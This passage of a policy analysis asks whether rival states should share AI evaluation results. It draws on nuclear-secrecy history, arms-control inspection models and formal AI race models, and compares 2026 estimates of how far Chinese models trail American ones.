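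Official scores for models already on the market would add little proof of what is possible, because a Chinese laboratory that can use an American model can test it directly. Outsiders cannot try models still in development, so a shared test before release could reveal a new ability months early, when the trailing state would gain most from knowing that it was worth pursuing.

The reply is weaker against the domestic effects. In 1957 US officials already knew roughly what the Soviet Union could do, but Sputnik still changed their budgets. An official result would also carry more authority at home than an outside estimate, because a minister would find it harder to dismiss a figure for the gap that his own government had helped to produce than one from a think tank.

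This reply also weakens supporters' own case for disclosure. If rivals already know the gap well enough for an official exchange to do no harm, they should already have lost most of the worst-case fears the exchange is meant to remove. The benefit would then have to come mainly from each government knowing what the other knows, and from the habit of talking, rather than from the figures.

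## The case that secrecy protects the weaker side

A trailing state may refuse to share test results even if it does not expect them to speed up the race. The leader has reason to be careful as long as it is unsure how strong its rival is. With exact figures, the leader would know where the rival is weak and roughly how long the weakness will last. Chinese strategists have reasoned this way about nuclear weapons for decades.

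### China's nuclear secrecy

In May 2010 the United States announced that it had 5,113 nuclear weapons. China published no total, but an outside estimate put its arsenal at about 240. Many analysts thought Washington was partly trying to press China to publish its own figure, according to *Transparency Conceals Fear* (Teng 2010).

Wu Riqiang, then at Renmin University in Beijing, explained the thinking behind this secrecy in *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013). American and Soviet planners wanted assured retaliation, with enough weapons surviving a surprise attack to strike back. China could not count on that because its missile submarines were noisy, it stored most warheads apart from their missiles, and its mobile missiles travelled with convoys of service trucks and could fire only from sites surveyed in advance. It relied instead on "first strike uncertainty", the chance that an attacker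 would miss some weapons and suffer retaliation.

Suppose an attacker has found 20 of a weaker state's missiles and can destroy them all, but thinks there is a one in five chance that the state has others. An attack then carries a one in five risk of losing a city. If the weaker state truthfully declares that it has 20 missiles, that risk disappears, even though the state has not revealed where any of them are.

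Experts disagree about how much doubt is enough to deter an attack. Wu quotes the former British defence secretary Denis Healey, who thought a 5 per cent credibility of American retaliation would deter the Soviet Union. The American scholars Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have argued that the United States could destroy China's whole force in a first strike, but Wu replies that they assume perfect intelligence. In *Living with Uncertainty*, he modelled attacks on China by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010. Chinese retaliation was far from assured in every case, and he concluded that China sets a very low bar for effective deterrence. No nuclear power has attacked China, which fits his account but doesn't prove it, since China's rivals may have had other reasons to hold back.

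Worst-case planning made Britain build more battleships in 1909, but in Wu's account it makes both sides cautious, because each knows the limits of its own ability to retaliate and tends to overestimate the other's. Secrecy also hid China's early problems. Foreign governments probably assumed that any missile China deployed was ready to fire, when its missile force took years to become able to launch on its own.

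Doubt about a state's strength can make a rival less willing to attack but also more willing to buy weapons. A few analysts claimed that China had thousands of warheads. Wu, working from estimates of China's nuclear material, put the number at 200 to 300. He later wrote that such overestimates had led some foreign scholars to oppose further cuts in their own countries' arsenals.

### Who should disclose first

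Wu surveyed the Chinese debate in a chapter of the Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*. Most Chinese scholars think stronger countries should be more open, because openness does them little harm and lets them put pressure on weaker ones. The United States has thousands of warheads, so it could publish its exact total without weakening its deterrent. These scholars also think intentions matter more than capabilities, and point to China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Western scholars tend to reply that a government can change its intentions overnight, while an arsenal takes years to build.

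Some Chinese writers disagree with the official caution. Yang Chengjun, for example, calls excessive secrecy a sign of low confidence and thinks China should be more open. But the official position has changed little. In a 2026 report on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs still promised maximum transparency "without compromising national security".

China has sometimes been much more open than this reasoning suggests. In the 1980s and 1990s it let American visitors into almost all of its facilities for nuclear weapons research and development. According to Wu, Chinese officials knew some visitors were intelligence officers, but relations were good enough for them to accept it. The exchanges stopped after a 1999 US congressional report accused China of stealing warhead designs. China was far weaker than the United States throughout, so weakness alone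 can't explain its secrecy, which also depended on what Chinese leaders thought the Americans would do with the information.

Growing strength, like trust, may make a weaker state more open. China has expanded its arsenal after decades of what the Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls a modest nuclear strategy. Wu has since argued that greater confidence in the arsenal's security might let China take part in measures to reduce nuclear risk, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*. If AI follows the same pattern, a trailing state will become more willing to share its scores as it catches up. That is also when sharing them would give both sides the most reason to cut safety testing, because the scores would show that the race is close.

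### Inspection without disarmament

In the 1950s, Soviet diplomats said they would accept inspectors who checked that both sides were disarming, but they called inspection without disarmament spying. Their 1959 proposal for general disarmament still acknowledged that inspections, though necessary, would reveal information harmful to security (Coe and Vaynman 2019, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*).

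In Coe and Vaynman's model, state A offers state B better terms in return for not arming. Inspections must be thorough enough to deter B from cheating, but must not reveal so much that A would rather attack or build more weapons of its own than keep the bargain. They think the difficulty of meeting both conditions is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons.

A simplified version of their calculation shows how the two requirements can conflict. Suppose a secret weapons programme would cost B 1 unit and have a 20 per cent chance of success, and success would be worth 65 units. B's expected gain from cheating is 0.2 × 65 − 1, or 12 units. The agreement saves 20 units by avoiding an arms race, and A can offer B up to that amount for complying. B loses this reward if the programme succeeds, because A will then see the new weapons, or if it fails and inspectors discover it.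 If A offers all 20 units and inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of discovering a failed programme, B's expected loss is 20 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), which is also 12. Less thorough inspections would leave B with a reason to cheat. But if inspections with even a 40 per cent chance of discovery would reveal enough about B's defences to make an attack attractive, no level of inspection satisfies both sides.

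The model implies that some agreement is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, if inspection reveals nothing else of military value. The obstacle to agreement is the other military information that inspectors learn by accident. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of its land and air forces partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The minister in charge of the navy worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", and British officials feared that France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

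After the 1991 Gulf War, the office that hid Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also guarded his life. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but Saddam still obstructed inspections of his palaces and guards. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

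Secrecy did not save Saddam Hussein. Debs and Monteiro (2013) argue in *Known Unknowns* that secrecy can backfire: if a state could arm undetected, its rival may attack without waiting for firm evidence. China's secrecy concerned weapons it already had and could use to retaliate, whereas the doubt about Iraq was whether it would soon have such weapons, which gave the United States a reason to act early.

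Secrecy may also protect officials more than the state. In the 1980s, Soviet political leaders concluded that their generals were resisting inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power. The leaders accepted inspections in the 1987 treaty banning land-based intermediate-range missiles, after the United States and the Soviet Union had found less revealing ways to inspect.

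Nobody has proposed pairing the AI evaluations now under discussion with limits on either side's models. A trailing state that took part would therefore reveal its capabilities without winning any restraint from the leader. Soviet diplomats rejected a similar arrangement when they refused inspection without disarmament.

### Keeping a rival guessing

A state may want secrecy even if it has no weakness to hide. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) studies models in which two states buy arms and then bargain, and go to war if they fail to agree. Neither state starts with any secrets, but each has an incentive to keep the other guessing about how much it has bought, even though this creates a risk of war.

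Suppose everyone expects B to buy 100 missiles, and A makes concessions accordingly. If A cannot count the missiles, B can buy 50, keep the savings and still collect the concessions. A anticipates this and offers less, which gives B a reason to buy more than A now expects. Neither side can settle on a predictable choice, and A may eventually make a low offer when B is strong enough to prefer war. A reliable count would remove this danger, but it would also end B's chance of winning concessions for weapons it does not have.

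Some capabilities lose their value once a rival knows about them. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long consider this problem for secret military capabilities in peacetime. If a navy reveals that it can track enemy submarines, the enemy may make them quieter. If the navy keeps this ability secret, the enemy will not be impressed by it, and the navy gains no political advantage. Green and Long find that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they could replace it and when they doubt that the rival can counter it.

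States can also reveal one strength while concealing the rest. China's J-20 stealth fighter made its first flight in January 2011, a few hours before US Defense Secretary Robert Gates met President Hu Jintao. Gates took the disclosure as a personal insult, according to Wu's account of Gates's memoirs. A shared evaluation would take away most of this freedom to choose what to reveal. If a state could publish only its best results, it would have little reason to object to sharing.

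### What an AI score gives away

An AI score is much less useful to an attacker than a list of missile sites. If Washington learned that China's best model completes 35 of 100 cyber tasks, it would not know where the model was running. Destroying one data centre would not disarm China either, because developers can keep copies of a model elsewhere. China also has nuclear weapons, so revealing a low AI score would not leave it defenceless.

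More detailed results could seriously harm the weaker side. Suppose they showed that a Chinese model broke into 70 per cent of networks protected only by passwords and none of those that required a physical security key. The United States would know which networks to fix first, and fixing them would remove much of the model's value as a weapon. Tests of how a model behaves under attack could reveal even more. If China used the model to defend its own networks, a record of the tricks that fooled it would help an intruder. An overall score would reveal neither, though it would still help the leading state judge how long its advantage might last.

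The tests themselves may also be sensitive. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that evaluations involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons can expose national security information to a partner. They think research on verification methods and shared protocols may be a better area for rivals to cooperate in.

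### Trust and superintelligence

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply Coe and Vaynman's argument to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call the race to build it a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if it believed that the other would too. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice whenever a state thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. Verification could therefore be worth having even if it were far from perfect.

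One argument for pessimism about AI arms control in general draws on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), a study of technologies with both civilian and military uses. Inspectors must see more when the two uses are harder to tell apart, and they will come across more secrets when a state uses the technology more widely. Both problems apply to general-purpose AI, whose civilian and military uses are widespread and hard to tell apart.

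Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easier to check because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and a state could keep it separate from the computers that run its military AI. This may be too hopeful, since satellite images cannot show whether a large data centre is training a superintelligence or the next commercial model. Their proposal would also reveal only whether a forbidden project exists, while shared evaluations would measure the general-purpose models they consider hardest to control.

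### When the leader can download the models

Secrecy can protect a state only if its rival has no other way to find out what it is hiding. Many of China's strongest models are open-weight, so American testers can download them, remove their refusal training and study how they fail, without having to tell Beijing what they find.

The United States can test China's published models thoroughly and in secret. Chinese testers cannot do the same with the strongest American models, because the companies that build them mostly keep the weights private. Testers can reach a released model only through the company's own service, if at all. The company can see what they ask, block dangerous requests and close their accounts, so they get only a partial view of what the model can do.

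Washington would have more reason than Beijing to refuse an official exchange of scores on released models, which reverses part of the case for secrecy. China would give up little, because it has already exposed those models to testing, and it would gain results from American tests with full access, which it cannot run itself. Washington would learn little that it could not find out alone.

Secrecy still protects models that Chinese developers have not released. Washington can test the models it downloads to learn the minimum China is capable of, but it can't rule out a stronger one in a government laboratory. If American officials feared that such a model could shut down a power grid, they might be more careful in a crisis. Beijing would give up that advantage by sharing scores for its best unreleased models, so it would probably resist sharing those scores most. Beijing could create more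 doubt by telling companies to stop publishing their strongest models, but the companies would then lose many of the foreign users and developers that open weights attract.

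## What formal models say: it depends on the size of the gap

Bostrom's warning that transparency about capabilities makes a race more dangerous rests on a small mathematical model. Later researchers relaxed some of the model's assumptions and found that disclosure tends to make a race safer when the gap in capabilities is wide and more dangerous when it is narrow.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Suppose the teams are two states. Each has a capability, x, which represents its talent, money and computing power, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a state down, so its performance is x − s, and the state with the higher performance wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A state with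 capability 0.8 and safety 0.4 therefore performs at 0.4 and has a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it wins.

A state values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a safe victory by its rival at 1 − η, where η stands for enmity. If η is 0.9, the rival's safe victory is worth only 0.1, hardly better than a disaster. If η is 0, the state does not mind who wins and has no reason to hurry.

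Each state's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and some maximum, and both states know this range. For now the maximum is 1. The predicted outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither state can gain by changing its choice alone. This outcome depends on what the states know, and a shared evaluation would take each state from knowing only its own capability to knowing both.

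### When each state knows only itself

A state that does not know its rival's capability does best to set its safety at a fixed fraction, f, of its own capability. If both states follow this rule, each performs at (1 − f) times its capability, so the more capable one wins.

To find f, suppose a state cuts its safety by a tiny amount, d. Its performance rises by d, just as if it had d/(1 − f) more capability, and its chance of winning rises by the same d/(1 − f). The races it gains this way are against rivals almost exactly as capable and careful as itself. In each of them it swaps a rival's victory worth (1 − η)s for its own victory worth s, and so gains ηs. But it would have won a share x of all races anyway, and each of those is now more likely to end in disaster by d. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

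ηs × d/(1 − f) = x × d

Replacing s with fx and cancelling leaves ηf = 1 − f, so f = 1/(1 + η). At an enmity of 0.9, a state's safety is x/1.9, or about 53 per cent of its capability. Strong states are more careful because they expect to win and they have more to lose from a disaster.

### When both know the gap

Once both capabilities are public, the leader can work out how careful it can be and still win. If the leader's safety is s, the trailing state can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under s − gap, and winning that way is worth s − gap to the trailing state. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − η)s. The trailing state lets the leader win as long as (1 − η)s is at least s − gap, which simplifies to s ≤ gap/η. The leader therefore sets its safety at gap/η, or at 1 if the gap is larger than η.

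If a leader has a capability of 0.8, a trailing state has 0.5, and neither knows the other's capability, the leader's safety is 0.8/1.9, or 0.42. When both learn that the gap is 0.3, the leader cuts its safety to 0.3/0.9, or 0.33, and the chance of disaster rises from 58 to 67 per cent. If the capabilities are instead 0.95 and 0.05, the leader's safety without disclosure is 0.50. When both learn that the gap is 0.9, the leader can take every precaution, and the chance of disaster falls from 50 per cent to zero.

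Disclosure makes the leader more careful when the gap is more than η/(1 + η) of the leader's capability, where η is the enmity between the rivals. With an enmity of 0.9, the threshold is about 47 per cent. If every capability from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the gap is that wide in 53 per cent of races. With an enmity of 0.5, the threshold drops to 33 per cent, so less hostile rivals can safely reveal a narrower gap.

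A government could not easily apply the 47 per cent rule, because a test does not measure capability on a scale with a true zero. The formula for a known gap is easier to apply if performance is measured in time. Suppose a state would need six months to take full precautions. At an enmity of 0.9, a state known to be 5.4 months ahead could take all of them, while one known to be three months ahead would take only 56 per cent.

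The trailing state never becomes very careful. In the narrow race, disclosure cuts its safety from 0.26 to 0.03, because it stays just close enough to threaten the leader. In the wide race, its safety rises only from 0.03 to 0.10, but this low safety does no harm in the model because the trailing state never wins. Revealing a wide gap helps because the leader slows down, which depends on the leader wanting to use its lead for safety.

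### Sharing before the gap is known

Governments would have to decide whether to share results before knowing the gap, so the average risk over all possible gaps also matters. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give the following chances of disaster for two states.

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Neither knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
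| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 0.9 | 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |

According to the paper's abstract, danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. This is an information hazard, a harm caused by spreading true information. But in the table, moving from private to public knowledge lowers the risk in the first two rows and clearly raises it only in the last. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the paper that public knowledge can be safer when enmity and the maximum capability are both low.

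Raising the maximum capability makes capability more important, because a state can still gain at most 1 by dropping all its precautions. When states know only their own capability, only weak ones take large risks, and a weak state wins only if its rival is also weak, which is rare when the maximum is 3. States that know each other's capabilities take risks whenever they are close in capability, even if both are strong, and this happens more often than both being weak.

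Learning about oneself is more harmful in this model than learning about a rival. In the second row, it raises the risk from 44 to 65 per cent. A state that knows nothing expects to win half the time and keeps a moderate level of safety, while one that discovers it is weak takes greater risks. Shared tests could have this effect if they showed a government that its own models were worse than it had thought. But few governments start out knowing so little, and the table leaves out any benefit from what they might learn about the dangers.

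### Adding luck

The most capable state does not always win a real technology race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, gave luck a part by adding a number called decisiveness, m, which sets how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A state's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead))

where e is about 2.718 and the lead is the state's performance minus its rival's. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning at m = 1, 65 per cent at m = 6 and 88 per cent at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins, as in the older model.

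Luck matters most when two states learn that they are level. In the older model this is the worst thing they could learn, because any small cut in precautions wins the race, so both end up taking none. When luck also affects who wins, a cut of d raises a state's chance of winning by only about md/4. Winning rather than losing is worth ηs, where η is enmity and s is the state's level of safety. But the cut also lowers safety by d in the half of races the state would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when ηs × m/4 = 1/2, which gives s = 2/(mη). With an enmity of 0.9, level rivals take every precaution if m is 2.2 or less. As m rises and luck matters less, their safety falls to 0.37 at m = 6 and 0.11 at m = 20.

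Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge except when decisiveness is high. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, the risks under public and private knowledge are equal near m = 6. This crossover point deserves little weight. At the same values, the two risks are almost identical when m is unlimited (third row of the table), so the advantage of secrecy above m = 6 must eventually fade. With a maximum capability of 1, disclosure is slightly safer even in the limit, but with a maximum of 3, secrecy halves the risk.

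The paper also gives a condition for disclosure to be riskier when m is unlimited, but it appears to contain a misprint, with (1 + η)³ where the formulas give (1 + η)². The corrected condition is that the maximum capability exceeds ((1 + η)² + η²)/(3η), and it applies when the maximum is at least 1 + η. At an enmity of 0.9, every such maximum meets the condition. When smaller maximums are included, disclosure is riskier above about 1.44, which is almost exactly the maximum in the main example.

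Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low early in a technology's development and high near the end, when everyone can see what remains to be done. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it greatly increased its spending.

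In 2023, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager thought AI was still at an early stage, citing an expert survey that gave even odds of AI outperforming people at all tasks by 2060. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that many researchers and decision-makers now expect AI to match the best people in every cognitive field within ten years. If they are right, the race may be closer to its decisive stage than the 2023 paper assumed, and the case for disclosure is weaker. In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out that leading laboratories regularly published their results and still invested heavily in safety, contrary to the older model's prediction. This is some evidence that luck mattered then, although the companies may have had other reasons to invest in safety.

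### A trailing state that can still gamble

When decisiveness is unlimited, a state that is far enough behind has no chance of winning, whatever it does. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 draft by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models a contest in which such a state can still win. In its model, two states learn about a risky technology over time, and each can use it immediately or wait until it understands it better.

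Suppose a disaster does 1 unit of harm to each state and losing safely does 0.8. If the trailing state waits, it will almost certainly lose, so its expected harm is about 0.8. If it gambles now, it has a 45 per cent chance of winning, a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a 40 per cent chance of achieving nothing and then losing. The expected harm from gambling is 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.47, so the state gambles. If losing did only 0.1 units of harm, the expected harm from gambling would be 0.19 and the state would wait. It would also wait if its technology were so poor that a gamble had only a 2 per cent chance of success and the same chance of disaster, because the expected harm from gambling would then be 0.81.

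Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find the same pattern. When rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state holds back unless it catches up, so a gap is safer than a tie. When hostility is high and the trailing state is capable, it cuts corners while it is behind. Catching up then lowers the shared risk, because the state can get the same performance from a technology it understands better.

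Both states can see the gap throughout the model, so it has no secrecy case to compare with disclosure. But it suggests that a wide gap is not always good news. A government may learn that it is well behind but still has a chance if it acts immediately, and a country with strong AI models and a hostile rival could easily be in that position.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found something similar when they let the loser's precautions affect the risk of disaster. The risk rose whether or not the states knew each other's capabilities, partly because each state benefited less from its own precautions. This assumption seems closer to the case of AI, where a model that escapes from a trailing state's laboratory could do harm even if it was never the world's best.

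### What the two models leave out

In both models, a state's capability is fixed before the race begins. The state can drop precautions, but it cannot hire researchers, buy chips or start a crash programme. The models therefore cannot represent the American reaction to Sputnik, which was mainly to spend more. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that technology races are usually too short for military budgets to grow much. Their own example of the atomic bomb suggests otherwise, since the Manhattan Project took up 0.4 per cent of American national income by 1944.

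An evaluation score would also be closer to performance, x − s, than to capability, x, in the models, because an evaluation tests a finished AI. A state could score well because it has excellent researchers or because it has neglected safety. A rival that mistook the score for capability would overestimate how far ahead that state could stay while taking proper care.

Both models also assume that states know how much danger remains at each level of precaution, but states run danger tests because they do not know this. Neither model can therefore represent the main benefit Christiano saw in sharing results, which is that people take more care once they see the danger.

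These models also assume that disclosure is complete, truthful and free of side effects. No one hides a strong AI system or learns how to copy one, and no one can respond to bad news by attacking. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) drops the last assumption. In its model, a leader may gain a decisive advantage, and the trailing state may start a preventive conflict because it does not know whether the leader would use that advantage to violate its sovereignty. Revealing a wide gap, which is safest in the older model, could therefore alarm the trailing state most.

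How much the winner would gain is also uncertain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first state to build such an AI could dominate the others completely. In the model, enmity (η) measures what a state loses when its rival wins safely, so it is lower if losing is less terrible than governments fear. At η = 0.5, the leader needs a gap of only 0.5 to take every precaution, compared with 0.9 at η = 0.9. Persuading both governments that losing would be survivable could therefore help more than giving them accurate figures.

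### Races that last longer than one round

In a longer race, states can respond to each other's choices, and openness also lets them notice when a rival breaks a promise to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance while safety research moves forward at a steady pace. Once the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

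The firms can agree to go no faster than safety research, but each is tempted to race in secret. Suppose safety research moves at half the firms' top speed and new models stay hidden for eight months before release. A firm that cheats for those eight months ends up ahead of its honest rival by four months of work at top speed. When the risk of disaster is very low, the firms will not keep to the safe pace however open they are. When the risk is moderate, they can keep to it only if the hidden period is short enough, and when the risk is high enough, they can do so even with long delays. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps through outside evaluators who work inside the company.

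One exchange of scores would provide little of this benefit. States would need to test unreleased models often and share the results, which are the ones a trailing state has most reason to protect. The cooperative outcome also requires a firm that is slightly ahead to slow down until its rival catches up, but Bessent has said that American laboratories need to keep their lead.

Faster news does not always help. The earlier model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that stopping is permanent and that each firm fears its rival may never stop. With quick news, a firm can be more confident that a willing rival will soon follow if it stops first. But the firm also loses less by racing until its rival has stopped, and if both wait for the other to stop first, neither stops.

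In one of their examples, each firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is the kind that would stop. An agreement to stop together can hold if news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, but it breaks down if the news takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units. If the news arrives faster still, stopping becomes worthwhile again, because a firm that stops first can expect a quick response. The units do not correspond to months, so the example shows only that a modest improvement in openness can be worse than no improvement.

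Few other recent models cover the effects of revealing the gap. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two identical players, so there is no gap to reveal. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives one state a head start and uses a formula for winning much like the one above, but takes the size of the head start as given. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, ask how wide the gap can be before a bargain to share technology stops working.

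### Four historical cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four historical cases, which they sort by the size of the gap and by what the rivals knew. The table gives their judgement of how much risk the trailing state took.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities private | South African nuclear programme: low | US-Soviet missile race: high |
| Capabilities public | Space race: high | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low |

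The pattern fits the model perfectly, but the authors chose one case for each combination, and some of the cases fit only loosely. South Africa built its bombs in secret, and no rival raced to match them. But the powerful states it was hiding them from were the United States and the Soviet Union, and it was never close to either in power. In the missile race, American planners wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, whereas states in the model only lack information about their rivals. And Eisenhower's government, unlike the public, knew before Sputnik that a Soviet launch was likely.

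The cases also involve different risks from the model, which is about states that cut safety precautions. The missile case is about how many weapons the United States built, and the treaty case is about countries that chose not to build any. Emery-Xu and colleagues think Argentina and Brazil stayed out because the gap with the nuclear powers was public and a race would have been futile. But both countries ran secret uranium enrichment programmes for years before they joined the treaty in the 1990s, although the gap was just as visible then. The treaty also offered members help with peaceful nuclear technology, and pursuing a bomb risked retaliation, so states had good reasons to hold back regardless of what they knew about the gap.

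## Whether evaluations can show the true gap

All four positions assume that a shared evaluation gives both governments an accurate measure of the gap. Several groups have measured how far Chinese models trail American ones, and their estimates differ even for the same model. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026, they range from two months to eight. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, if enmity is 0.9 and full precautions require six months, a leader takes 37 per cent of the precautions when its known lead is two months and all of them when it is eight.

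### How CAISI arrived at eight months

A plain average of test scores is a poor measure of a model, because it depends on how hard the tests were and few models have taken all the same ones. CAISI (2026) instead adapted item response theory, a method for comparing students who answer exam questions of varying difficulty. AI models take the place of the students, and test tasks take the place of the questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

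σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

This is the same S-shaped curve that Emery-Xu and colleagues used for the chance of winning a race. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI could not observe θ or δ directly, so it found the values that best fitted the record of successes and failures. It used 35 models and 16 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

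CAISI then expressed ability in points, with every 200 points tripling the odds of solving a given task. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800. The difference is 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds were 3^(460/200), or about 12.5, times as high. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek would succeed 7 per cent of the time. The same gap looks much smaller on easy tasks. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 99 per cent of the time, DeepSeek would still solve it 89 per cent of the time.

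CAISI converted the gap in scores into months by finding an earlier American model at DeepSeek's level. That model was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI also fitted one trend line to the successive best American models and another to the best Chinese ones, and the lines were about eight months apart as well.

The margin of error on each score was 28 points. The American frontier had risen from about 800 points to 1,260 in eight months, or 58 points a month, so 28 points equals about two weeks of progress. The margin covers chance variation in the results but not the choice of tests, which mattered much more.

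### Different tests, different gaps

DeepSeek's own published scores put V4 Pro roughly level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. But the company's technical paper put the lag at "approximately 3 to 6 months", as Chris McGuire pointed out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026).

CAISI chose its tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look weak. Two of the tests used questions that are not public. On one of these, which requires a model to rewrite a working program in a different programming language, DeepSeek scored 44 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 60. But on a well-known public test of graduate-level science, DeepSeek scored 90 and Opus 4.6 scored 91.

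*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 8 to 10 months on private tests and by 4 to 6 months on public ones. Public test questions circulate online and can end up in a model's training data, so the model may repeat an answer instead of working it out. Developers can also tune a model for the tests that customers look at. Leaks and tuning may not explain the whole difference, though, since private tests are often newer and harder.

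Results for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, show how much the measured gap can depend on the test. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Moonshot's competitor Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 465* that the model typically matched or slightly trailed the best American models on the usual benchmarks, although he suspected that Moonshot had tuned it to them. A week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI published hacking results in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The testers gave each model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs and asked it to build attacks. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The strongest American models achieved it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 on none.

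In a simulated company network where a full attack takes 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which the average alone would not show. It evidently had the necessary skills but could not use them reliably.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a reason for the mismatch. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so such answers would teach a model a lot about programming and little about attacks. This explanation depends on an accusation that the test results cannot prove. An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, showed a similar mismatch when CAISI tested it in late 2025. It scored 93 per cent to GPT-5's 92 on one mathematics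 contest, but 40 to GPT-5's 74 on a set of hacking challenges. A single number of months therefore cannot describe the gap when a state is level in one field and far behind in another.

### The published estimates

Most testers convert scores into months as CAISI did, by finding an earlier closed model with a similar score. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* does this for hacking, as does Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the group's findings on other abilities. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers both hacking and general ability in a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The latest official assessment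 is UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published on 8 December 2026.

| Tester, 2026 | Model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May | Best open-weight models | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
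| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |
| UK AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 5 months |

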